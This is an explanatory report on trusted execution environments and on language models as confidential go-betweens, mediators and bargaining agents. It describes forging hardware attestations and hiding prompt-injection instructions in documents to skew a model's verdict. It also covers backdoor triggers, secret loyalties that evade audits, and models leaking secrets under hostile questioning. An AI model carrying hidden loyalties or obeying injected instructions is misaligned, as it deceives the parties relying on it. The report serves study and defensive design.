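In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated its position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

The companies had not promised to stop such attacks. A technical paper from Intel (2026) lists only partial protection of secrecy against physical attackers, and no protection against an attacker who puts old data back into memory. The encryption is reliable only if the attacker sees the encrypted memory just once, for example by stealing a memory chip.

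A fix would probably need new hardware. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption on existing chips with an update. An earlier version of SGX, for personal computers, resisted this kind of attack, but it could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel wanted to protect up to a terabyte on servers. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

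AMD has been willing to fix some physical attacks. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that could let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD considered this attack out of scope too, but released updates for several generations of server chips.

Two other attacks from 2026 are harder to excuse, because they need no physical access and AMD's SEV-SNP was designed to withstand a hostile host. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) showed that malicious software on the host could misdirect traffic inside an AMD processor so that the security processor set up the protection incorrectly. The attacker could then read and change the victim's memory and forge attestation reports. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) broke SEV-SNP by making the security processor write data chosen by the attacker. Software attacks can often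 be fixed with a patch, and a rival can refuse to deal with a machine whose report shows old firmware.

### When the owner is the attacker

Ordinary cloud customers have some reason not to worry much about the physical attacks, because a large provider has little interest in any one customer's secrets and would lose a great deal if it were caught stealing them. The Ritual employee's post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, saying that "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business". The post also describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical security. To use TEE.fail there, someone would have to smuggle in the equipment, install it on a running server and get the data out, and several people would probably notice.

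But suppose A is the attacker and the server in the example is in A's building, so the guards there don't protect B. A already controls the operating system, can take as long as it likes, and doesn't have to hide the equipment from its staff. It can extract a signing key from an Intel chip beforehand and run an imitation of the agreed program on an ordinary computer. When B sends its nonce, A returns a report with the right hash, the right nonce and a valid signature. B's checks all succeed, so B sends its figure of 30. A now knows it can demand 70 units instead of settling for 60, and B can't find out why the negotiation went badly.

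AMD's threat model has the same problem. Asad and colleagues note that the company hosting a machine usually also runs its hypervisor. AMD doesn't trust that company to run the software honestly, but does trust it not to attack the hardware. This is reasonable for a cloud provider with a reputation to protect, but a state that hosts a rival's secrets may have strong reason to attack both the software and the hardware.

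Blockchain networks offer some evidence of what happens when parties with a motive to cheat own the machines. BuilderNet, which processes millions of dollars in value each month, uses TDX to stop the operators who assemble blocks of Ethereum transactions from exploiting what they see. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. Other networks let anyone with a valid attestation join, wherever their machine was. The Ritual employee found that every network that published a response to the attacks either already had further controls on who could run a machine or added them afterwards.

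The problem is much smaller when the rivals only need a correct answer and don't mind showing each other the inputs. Each can then run the program on its own machine and compare results, and one honest machine is enough to expose a false answer. Extra copies of secret data increase the risk of theft, since an attacker can steal the data from any machine that holds it. Secret Network kept one master key on all its validators, the computers that confirm transactions, so breaking into one exposed the whole network.

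### Taking the machine out of a rival's hands

The simplest remedy is to put the machine in a neutral place. B then needs proof that it is talking to that machine and not to one on A's premises. Normal attestation does not provide this, as *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies (2025)* pointed out before the attacks. In Sakurai's solution, the host signs a list of its chips' identity numbers, and B checks that the number in the attestation is on the list, which adds about five milliseconds. A can't get around this with a key stolen from its own chip, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that chip's number.

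Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one for registered cloud companies. The Proof of Cloud alliance instead sends people to look at the machines, and adds a machine to a shared register only after a majority vote. This approach seems better suited to rivals, since each side could send a witness.

All these schemes leave B trusting the host's guards and the government where the host is based. The Ritual employee notes that in 2023 the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and bar the recipient from telling its customers about the demand. The employee also speculates that Intel and AMD keep copies of their chips' root secrets, in which case a government with power over both the host and the manufacturer could defeat the protection. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so for a rival of the United States,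 moving the server to Switzerland would address US power over the host but not over the manufacturer.

Tamper-evident enclosures could make it safer to leave the machine with A. A seal shows B's inspectors that somebody has opened the case, but TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, so A may have extracted the secret long before they visit. Evidence of tampering is still a deterrent if B can retaliate or withdraw from the deal. An enclosure that erases its keys when someone opens it would be better, but B would have to trust the sensors and the people who installed them. B would also need to know that A hadn't extracted the signing key before the machine was sealed. Intel's chips have a reset function that replaces the machine's identity, so B's inspectors could insist on watching a reset just before they close the case.

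Another option is to split the secret across chips from several makers, so that breaking one chip reveals nothing. This protects against a back door in one company's products or a flaw in one design. It would have done much less against TEE.fail, which worked on both Intel and AMD. If all the chips are in A's building, A can attack them one after another. Different parties must therefore hold the pieces, for example on one machine in each rival's territory and a third elsewhere. This is secure multiparty computation again, with TEEs as an extra layer of defence, and it will be slower than using a single machine. The rivals must trust that nobody can break into enough of the machines to reconstruct the secret.

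Rivals could also design a chip together, as proposals for verifying AI treaties have suggested, and they might not need the most advanced factories to make it. *2.5D Root of Trust (2026)* describes processors made of several smaller chips mounted on a shared base layer, which carries all the traffic between them. The security features are in the base, so the other chips can come from untrusted suppliers. Manufacturers typically make such bases with old 65- or 90-nanometre technology, and the paper calls it highly realistic for a trusted domestic factory to produce them. However, a factory in one rival's country would be foreign to the other, so both would want inspectors there. They would also need a separate defence for any memory outside the package, which is where the 2025 attacks took place.

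The Trustless TEE Initiative, a research effort to build open-source secure hardware, aims to remove the need to trust a manufacturer. One of its projects is a signing chip that regenerates its key from tiny physical irregularities in its silicon instead of storing it. Probing the chip tends to destroy those irregularities. Another project aims to let people inspect a finished chip without damaging it. The Ritual employee describes the signing chip as a four-year programme and says that the full processor still needs a feasibility study. If these projects succeed, rivals will have to trust their own inspectors to confirm that the finished chips match the published design and that nobody swapped a chip after the inspection.

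## Language models as confidential go-betweens in secure hardware

The program that A and B ran on their shared server only had to add two numbers. But many secrets that matter between rivals are documents, such as designs, military plans and instructions to negotiators, and only a program that understands language can analyze them in much depth. A language model inside a TEE could process both sides' documents, answer an agreed question and then retain nothing from them.

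### The disclosure paradox

The sale of an idea shows why rivals might want a confidential go-between. A buyer won't pay for an idea without knowing what it is, but once the seller has explained it, the buyer has the idea and no reason to pay. Economists call this problem Arrow's paradox, after Kenneth Arrow, who described it in 1962.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, illustrate the risk of revealing an invention before being paid with John Harrison, the eighteenth-century English clockmaker who built a clock accurate enough to find a ship's longitude. He showed the clock to officials to claim a large public reward, then struggled for forty years to collect it. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) helps only if the seller can notice that the buyer has used the idea and prove it in court, so many inventors prefer to say nothing. Stephenson and colleagues cite Dushnitsky and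 Shaver, who studied 1,600 start-ups and found that many partnerships with investors never form because the founder may fear imitation.

Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, imagine an American agent in the Soviet Union who wants to sell the KGB a list of other agents' names. The KGB won't pay until it has checked the list, but once it has read the names, it no longer needs to pay. No KGB officer could credibly promise to forget the names if the sale fell through. A program can be relied on to forget them if it runs in a TEE that erases its memory and nobody has kept a copy, so a seller can show it information that they wouldn't show a person. Schlegel and Sun point out other uses, such as letting an auctioneer prove that it won't exploit the losing bids later.

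### Two agents bargaining in a TEE

Stephenson and colleagues propose replacing the NDA with two AI agents, one for the buyer and one for the seller, that bargain inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). Suppose an idea is worth 100 with the buyer's investment but only 40 if the seller develops it alone.

If the seller simply reveals the idea, the buyer can pay a price P and keep 100 − P, or pay nothing and keep 100. The buyer will pay nothing, and the seller will get 0. A seller who foresees this reveals nothing and develops the idea alone. The seller then gets 40, the buyer gets 0, and 60 units of possible value are lost.

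With a TEE, both sides first use attestation to check that the server is running the agreed program. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the idea. The seller's agent explains the idea to the buyer's agent, and the two negotiate. If both accept a price, the program releases the idea and the payment together. If either refuses, or time runs out, the program deletes the session. The buyer can no longer take the idea without paying, so the seller has no reason to hold anything back.

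Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents reach the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula that gives each side what it would have had without a deal plus half the gain from the deal. The gain here is 60, so the seller gets 40 + 30 = 70 and the buyer keeps 30. In general, if the seller could get a fraction α of the value without a deal, its share with a deal is (1 + α)/2.

A seller could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to prove that the idea has some valuable property. But the buyer would have to know which properties to ask about. In Stephenson and colleagues' example, a buyer looking for a forklift accepts proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little fuel, then discovers that the product is an elephant. Such a proof can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, confirming that a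 controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have steered rival programmes away from dead ends. An agent that can examine the whole idea can work out which properties to check, and it can't report the answers to the buyer unless there is a deal.

The agents will sometimes get the price wrong. In the model, the seller's agent rejects any offer below its proper share, and the budget limits how much the buyer's agent can overpay. Suppose the seller's share is 60% and ideas are worth anything from 0 to 100. Without a budget cap, random pricing errors of up to 40 units in either direction eliminate the buyer's expected gain. With the cap, the buyer still gains on average until the errors reach 60 units. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that even quite unreliable agents are worth using. But half of the errors are underpayments, which the seller's agent rejects, so half of the possible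 deals fail.

The budget also gives the buyer a way to bargain unfairly. If the buyer gives its agent only 45 units, the seller's agent must choose between accepting 45 and settling for the 40 that the seller could get alone. Without this limit, the seller would have got 70. The seller's agent could respond by handing over only part of the idea, or the two sides could agree to inspect the budget beforehand.

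### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

All of this depends on the TEE. To avoid relying on a single machine, Stephenson and colleagues would use secret sharing to divide the idea among several TEE providers, so that any k of them could reconstruct it but fewer would learn nothing. The idea is then safe as long as no group of k providers would find it profitable to collude.

Call the value of the secret V. Suppose each colluding provider's breach comes to light with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all k breaches stay hidden is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, and each provider then gets V/k. If any breach comes to light, each provider pays a penalty C. Collusion doesn't pay as long as

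(1 − p)<sup>k</sup> × V/k ≤ (1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>) × C

which rearranges to

V ≤ C × k(1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>) / (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

With three colluders and p = 0.2, the chance that all three stay hidden is 0.8³ = 0.512. The secret is safe up to 3 × 0.488/0.512, or about 2.9 times the penalty. With a single provider, it is safe only up to a quarter of the penalty. Requiring more colluders helps because they have to divide the proceeds and because any of them might expose the rest. (The inequality in the main text of *NDAI* has p<sup>k</sup> as the chance of detection, which is the chance that every breach comes to light. It doesn't lead to the threshold printed beside it, but the version in the appendix does.)

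Stephenson and colleagues also roughly estimate the limit in dollars. They expect the market for TEE cloud services to reach $15 billion a year, and assume that a provider caught stealing would lose this business for good. With the market split among five providers, C is about $7.5 billion. They set p at only 0.5% but assume that larger conspiracies are easier to spot, which gives three colluders a 4.4% chance of exposure. The limit is then about $1 billion. If larger conspiracies were no easier to spot, the same formula would give about $340 million.

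Even this may be too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that no single machine holds the whole idea, and the buyer's agent has to read it. Language models run far too slowly on divided data, so the idea would probably be assembled on one machine while the agents talked, and the much lower limit for a single provider would apply. The chance of detection, p, may also be close to zero, since the owner of a machine can extract its keys without the other side noticing. For small p the limit is roughly k²pC, which approaches zero as p does.

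Between states, the larger problem is enforcing the penalty. Unlike a cloud company, a defence ministry has no customers to lose, and no court can make it pay. A government could also order a company on its territory to hand over its share of the secret, then compensate the company for lost business. If nobody can collect C, the formula gives a limit of zero, however many providers share the secret. Retaliation could serve as the penalty, but only if the victim discovers the theft and is strong enough to retaliate.

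### A single model as referee

In an NDAI agreement, each side brings its own agent. Shumailov and colleagues propose a simpler arrangement, called a trusted capable model environment, in which both sides rely on one model as a neutral third party. The parties agree on the model, the exact prompt, what kind of data each may enter and which answers the model may give. For example, two research groups could each enter a list of current projects and learn only whether any overlap. A regulator could ask whether a company stores customers' passwords safely without seeing the company's code.

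The arrangement has three requirements. The model must be stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one session to the next. The system around it must control what information goes in and out, in a way the parties can verify. The model must also be capable and trustworthy.

In early 2025, Shumailov and colleagues noted that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips could not protect data in their own memory or guarantee statelessness, so operators would have to isolate the machines and switch them off between uses.

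Shumailov and colleagues concede that their guarantees are weaker than those of cryptography. A cryptographer can prove that a protocol computes a certain function, but nobody can prove that a model has correctly answered whether two research projects overlap, because the question has no exact definition. Models can also be bad at exactly defined questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now long out of date, was right only 35% of the time when checking whether a map-like graph was correctly coloured with three colours. It wrote correct code for the same check more often than that. So a go-between could leave any exactly defined part of a task to ordinary software, which both sides can inspect.

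### A working version

In September 2026, Duddu and He described what they say is the first implementation, which they call a trusted model environment. They tested it on three tasks:

- **Questions about a document.** One party enters a confidential document, and others ask questions about it.
- **Comparing private lists.** Several parties find out which categories their lists have in common. Two banks could learn that both have flagged accounts linked to shell companies, without naming any accounts.
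- **Searching a database.** Parties ask questions about a private collection of records, and the server's owner can't tell which records were relevant.

A TEE stops the server's owner from reading the documents, but the model can still repeat their contents in its answers. Without further protection, Ministral-8B revealed secrets in response to hostile questions every time in all three tasks.

Duddu and He first train the model not to repeat secrets word for word, using a method called latent adversarial training. It solves

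min<sub>θ</sub> E[max<sub>‖δ‖≤ε</sub> −log(1 − P<sub>θ</sub>(secret | x, q; h + δ))] + β E[KL(P<sub>θ</sub> ‖ P<sub>θ₀</sub>)]

Here x is the document, q is the question, h is the model's internal state partway through its calculation, and θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the model's behaviour. P<sub>θ</sub>(secret) is the probability that the answer discloses a secret. The inner step searches for a small disturbance δ to the internal state that makes a leak as likely as possible. The outer step adjusts the model to make a leak as unlikely as possible despite that disturbance. The last term penalises departures from the original model, so that the adjusted model stays useful for other tasks.

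A model trained in this way might still describe a secret in other words, so a second model checks every answer for hints and paraphrases and rewrites it to remove any it finds. To keep the server's owner from learning anything from response times, the system always generates the same number of tokens and discards the padding. When it searches a database, it reads every record in a fixed order to hide which ones are relevant.

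Duddu and He tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table shows the range of results across the models. The score measures how closely answers match the correct ones, with 1 as a perfect match. The leak rates are for hostile questions and include paraphrases.

| Task | Score, unprotected | Score, protected | Leaks, unprotected | Leaks, protected |
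|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 | 59–100% | 1–3% |
| Private lists | 0.68–0.78 | 0.64–0.69 | 49–100% | 2–4% |
| Database search | 0.64–0.69 | 0.62–0.67 | 80–100% | 0–3% |

Duddu and He also tried indirect questions, which ask the model to describe a secret or spell it out. The full system leaked in at most 5% of these cases, and the second model, which checks the answers, was essential to this result. For one model, Gemma, training alone raised leaks in the database task from 67% to 89%, and adding the check reduced them to 5%.

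The protection adds seconds of delay. The models needed 2 to 3 seconds to answer a question about a document, the check added 8.6 seconds, and rewriting an answer took another 29.4 seconds. Database searches slow down in proportion to the number of records, and Duddu and He consider searching more than 100,000 records impractical.

The system also produces signed statements about each step. One identifies the model by a hash of its weights. Another commits each party to its input without revealing it. A third ties together the model, the prompt, the inputs and the answer, and separate statements cover the check and any rewriting. A party can recompute the hashes for its own question and answer to confirm that nobody altered them. Signing added less than 0.2% to the running time, and hashing the weights at the start took about a minute. The statements are only as reliable as the hardware that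 signs them. Duddu and He used Intel's TDX, and TEE.fail had shown how to forge TDX attestations.

The real leak rates would probably be higher. Duddu and He identified secrets with an automatic tool that looked only for names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers, and they acknowledge that their figures are therefore a lower bound. A negotiator's most valuable secret might be a sentence such as "we would accept half", which contains none of these. Qwen3-8B checked the answers and then also counted the paraphrased leaks, so it may have missed the same leaks twice.

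A few per cent is also a lot if a rival can keep trying. If each hostile question had an independent 3% chance of exposing a secret, a rival who asked 100 of them would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Do agents speak more freely when they are safe?

Even perfectly secure hardware is of little use if the agents running on it won't share information. A language model can't directly detect where it is running, so it has to rely on evidence from its prompt and tools. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how models respond to this evidence.

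In one experiment, ten models acted as a seller's agent and replied to a buyer's request for the technical details of an invention. Some prompts said there was no trusted execution environment (TEE), while others said there was one and sometimes also required the model to call a tool that checked the attestation. The experiment covered ten inventions with five repetitions, for a total of 2,000 runs. Another model scored each reply from 0 (no details disclosed) to 1 (every detail disclosed).

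| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| No TEE | 0.30 |
| TEE, with no way to check | 0.45 |
| TEE, and the check succeeded | 0.47 |
| TEE, but the check failed | 0.09 |

A failed check made all ten models more guarded, although GPT-5.2 still scored 0.44. After a successful check, seven models disclosed more and three disclosed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.24 with no check to 0.64, while GPT-4o fell from 0.75 to 0.22. On average, models disclosed almost no more after a successful check than after an unsupported claim that the environment was secure.

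Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can recognise danger but can't reliably verify safety. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. None of the models actually ran in a TEE, and the "attestation" was a few lines of text that anyone could have written, so a model that stayed cautious may have been showing good judgement. The prompt also told the agents to weigh progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks, which gave them some reason to hold back in their first reply.

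An earlier test also suggests this, however. Bottazzi and Park had language models play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. When talks were confidential, the models exchanged fewer messages and formed fewer and weaker alliances, although the researchers had expected them to form more.

The seller may be able to avoid the problem by checking the attestation itself before it hands over the idea. It can then order its agent to disclose everything, so the agent doesn't need to judge whether the environment is safe. The order would have to be firm, because an agent that weighs the risks itself may still hold back.

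### Manipulating the go-between

Stephenson and colleagues' model assumes that a seller can hide part of an idea's value but can't exaggerate it. With a real language model, a seller could submit fabricated test results or a convincing description of a machine that doesn't work. The seller could also use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in the document that tell the language model to report that the invention is excellent. This works because a language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text.

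The go-between's other features make this kind of cheating easier. Attestation is of little use unless both sides know exactly which model is running, so each will usually have a copy. Shumailov and colleagues warn that open models let attackers prepare misleading inputs in advance. A could test thousands of versions of its document on its copy until it found one that reliably produced the answer it wanted. B would never see the document, and the program would delete it after the session. In an ordinary negotiation, B's experts might have noticed something odd in A's papers.

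Duddu and He tested whether hostile questions could extract secrets, but not whether a dishonest document could distort the answer. Their signed statements would still help an investigation. If A later had to show its document to an inspector, the inspector could use the hash to check whether it was the one A had entered. The two sides could agree in advance that an inspector would examine a random sample of sessions, though this would sacrifice some confidentiality.

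Restricting the inputs would also help, for example by having the parties fill in a form instead of writing freely. But tighter restrictions also reduce the need for a language model. The risk is smallest when the buyer can soon see whether the answer was right. Someone who buys an invention finds out whether it works, and the contract could delay part of the payment until then. But a state that asks whether its rival is planning an attack may learn that the answer was wrong only when the attack comes.

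### Secrets that honest answers reveal

As with secure multiparty computation, a correct answer can itself reveal a secret. Suppose A's minimum is a whole number from 1 to 100, and the model may answer only yes or no. B asks whether the minimum is above 50, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 25 or 75. If B keeps halving the range this way, seven questions are enough to find the exact number.

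Statelessness makes this harder to prevent, because a model that keeps no record of past sessions can't detect a series of related questions. The software around the model has to count the sessions, or both sides have to approve each one. B could also repeat the same question with a different false minimum each time, as a dishonest satellite operator could with invented orbits. The parties therefore need to limit the number of sessions as well as the form of the answers.

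### Bias and hidden loyalties

B may also suspect that the model favours A, perhaps because A's country produced it or because most of its training text reflects A's point of view. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider systematic political bias the least worrying form of tampering, because ordinary tests can reveal it. The two sides could give the model many invented disputes, swap the names of the parties, and see whether the answers change. This wouldn't find every bias, since real documents contain other clues to who wrote them, such as language and style. A go-between needs to be more even-handed than most systems, because even a slight bias could greatly benefit one side in a large dispute.

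A deliberate, hidden preference is harder to find. According to *a research agenda for secret loyalties*, a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally made it advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its users or auditors. The agenda's closest real example is from July 2025, when users found that xAI's Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. The company said it had not intended this.

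Attestation does not protect against a model with a back door, because such a model has a valid hash like any other. Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has already checked the model for back doors.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that defenders have something to look for because a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary. Rivals are well placed to use this, because each has an obvious suspect in the other. But Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that questioning a model rarely reveals a hidden loyalty. Knowing the suspected beneficiary helps somewhat, and checking the training data helps more.

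Confidentiality also makes it easier to cheat with disloyal models, some of which behave normally until their input contains a certain trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker normally has to get the trigger into the input without anyone noticing. In a confidential session, a party could put it in its own document, which the other side will never read.

Limiting the answers to yes or no would stop a disloyal model from passing on whole documents, but the model could still give the wrong answer. To guard against this, the two sides could each choose a model, run both in the TEE, and accept an answer only if the models agree. B's model would then catch a false "yes" from A's. However, either model could block a deal by always answering "no", and each would have access to both sides' secrets. The TEE would therefore have to release only the joint answer.

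Each side should also bring its own tools for checking the models. The research agenda recommends that evaluation tools come from a different source than the systems they evaluate, because anyone who tampered with a model may also have tampered with tools from the same source.

A more ambitious solution is for the rivals to build the go-between together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that rivals could test each other's AI systems this way, since a government may not trust a foreign inspector with full access to its models but might trust a jointly built "evaluations bot". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that an AI auditor can design new tests during an audit, as a human inspector would, and that its operators can then wipe its memory of confidential information.

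To trust a jointly built model, both sides would have to inspect the training data and watch all of the training. Even that might not be enough, because according to the research agenda, harmless-looking data can pass on hidden traits. This seems most realistic for a small model like those Duddu and He used, which two governments could afford to train from scratch. But a small model would probably also be easier to fool with a cleverly written document, so rivals may have to choose between a model they can inspect thoroughly and one that is hard to manipulate.

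## AI in negotiation: from the Habermas Machine to bargaining agents

A confidential go-between can tell rivals whether a deal is possible, but somebody still has to work out the terms. AI systems can help as mediators, delegates or advisers. A mediator works for all the parties, who must trust it to be fair, and drafts text that they might all accept. A delegate bargains for one side, needs only that side's trust, and can make and accept offers without asking. An adviser helps a human negotiator, who keeps the final decision.

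### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built and named after Jürgen Habermas, a theorist who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe experiments with 5,734 people in the UK. Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never spoke to each other. For each question, the process took about 15 minutes:

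1. Each participant privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads the paragraphs and writes a number of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank these statements, based on that person's paragraph.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time by how many people prefer each. A statement that beats all the others wins. If the results go round in a circle, the narrowest victories count least.
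5. The participants rank the leading statements themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner.
6. The system uses the criticisms to write and select revised statements, and the participants vote again.

In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) call steps 3 and 4 a simulated election and report that they did the most to produce statements that people endorsed. Rankings also make exaggeration less useful. If the system instead added up how strongly people felt, anyone could gain influence by claiming to hate every statement but one.

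### What the experiments found

The researchers compared the machine with people by recruiting 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each as the mediator, who earned a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. But the human mediators were not professionals, and this comparison did not include a round of criticism. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly.

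People's views also moved closer together. The gap between the percentages of a group on each side of an issue grew by about eight points on average, as more members took the same side. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. A comparison group whose members only read and rated each other's opinions showed no such change. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, although views on Brexit did not move.

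The machine gave weight to minority opinions as well as the majority's. In divided groups, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, rising to 0.36 after the criticisms. That is reassuring for a citizens' assembly but could cause trouble between rivals, since a party that learned that criticisms shift the text would have reason to exaggerate them. The participants had little reason to do so, because the statements did not commit them to anything.

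### Mediators since 2024

To include more people, Tessler, Evans and colleagues have more recently suggested dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process with groups of tables. They warn that a statement written to please a very large group might have little substance.

Another approach is to let people send an AI representative. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user's agent interviews the user, keeps notes, and joins discussions while the user is away. The agents write opinions, propose group statements and rank them. At the time of the report, the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents.

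The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, opinions in the same discussion had an average similarity of 0.745 when agents worked from their notes, compared with 0.649 (based on only 33 opinions) when they had interviewed their users about the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that the models were filling in their own default views. If so, two rivals whose agents run on similar models might appear to agree on views that neither rival holds.

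Some people object to AI mediation altogether. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a study in which people were less willing to take part in a discussion if AI facilitated it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never meant consensus to be the goal of deliberation. This criticism matters less for rivals who need a text that both can sign.

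### A trial during a war

From April to July 2024, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used AI to look for common ground during the war in Gaza. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) ran the project with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil-society groups, and describe it in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza held separate dialogues, and then all three groups held a joint one.

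Participants answered questions anonymously and voted on each other's answers. One of the two methods for choosing among the answers gave each a score equal to its lowest level of support in any group:

score(s) = min<sub>G</sub> a(s, G)

where a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with answer s. An answer with 95% support on one side and 40% on the other scores 40%, so it loses to one with 70% and 65%. This prevents the side with more participants from outvoting the other. Models from OpenAI's GPT-4 series then turned the best answers into polished statements, human experts reviewed them, and the participants held a final vote. The result was five statements to world leaders and five to people in the region, each with at least 84% support on every side.

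The participants came from opposing sides of a real conflict, but all had chosen to work for peace, and none were negotiating for a government or an armed group. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study. It had no comparison group, so nobody knows how well ordinary discussion would have worked.

The United Nations has run more than 60 online dialogues on the platform that Konya and colleagues used, including one that the diplomat Stephanie Williams held during ceasefire negotiations in Libya. These dialogues collect and compare people's views to support the talks, but they do not bargain on behalf of the warring parties.

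### Delegates that bargain with each other

Delegates are easier to test at scale because two language models can negotiate without any people. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model now long out of date. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over things like the price of a chair or the terms of a lease. Agents with friendly instructions reached more deals but got less from each, while dominant agents got more from each. Separately, 259 people, including some who had written instructions, negotiated against the agents a total of 1,550 times. Their impressions correlated only moderately (0.54) with those of the AI agents. Prompt injection also worked, so some agents may have won by tampering with their opponents instead of out-bargaining them.

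Later experiments compared different models. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gave each buyer a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) had a buyer and a supplier agree on a quantity and a payment when only the buyer knew the demand for the product. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models ran a simulated business for a year and haggled with its suppliers.

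In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded employees' real belongings. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then posted offers and haggled with the other agents on the office messaging system, without checking back with the employee. The employees later met to exchange the goods.

| Experiment | Size | Deals reached | Value captured |
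|---|---|---|---|
| Bergemann and colleagues | 15,000 negotiations, 5 models | 86–98% when both sides could gain | On average, buyers got 24–47% of the gain and sellers 50–77%, depending on the model |
| Liang and Xu | 9,840 negotiations, 9 models | 98.9% | 95.4% of the possible gain, before any cost of delay |
| *E-Commerce Bench* | 18 models | At least 96% of completed negotiations with honest suppliers | 60–81% of the bargaining range; taking the first offer gives 50% |
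| Anthropic | 69 people, over 500 items | 186 deals | Just over $4,000 in total sales |

The agents can reach agreements, but they are less reliable at refusing bad ones. In a third of Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would leave at least one side with a loss. When OpenAI's o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 still sold at a loss in 11.5% of these cases. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted loss-making contracts 19.2% of the time, but the strongest group never did. A simple program that rejects any offer below a fixed limit would prevent this mistake, but it wouldn't stop an agent from accepting a poor deal just above the limit.

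None of these experiments involved real rivals. The limits were mostly numbers in a prompt, and Anthropic's participants were colleagues. Commercial use is more adversarial. Liang and Xu report that Walmart has used agents from the company Pactum to negotiate minor contracts with thousands of suppliers.

### When one side has the stronger model

Anthropic secretly ran extra versions of its market in which some people had Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, and others had the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller and $38 with Haiku.

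The people with the weaker agent did not notice, and a principal who can't tell that its agent is losing has no reason to replace it. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku.

The gap can be much wider than in Anthropic's market. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, o3 took 88% of the gain as a seller when the buyer was Gemini 2.5 Flash. It typically opened at three times its minimum price and then made large concessions. It also reached the most deals of any model in both roles, so its high opening prices did not usually drive buyers away.

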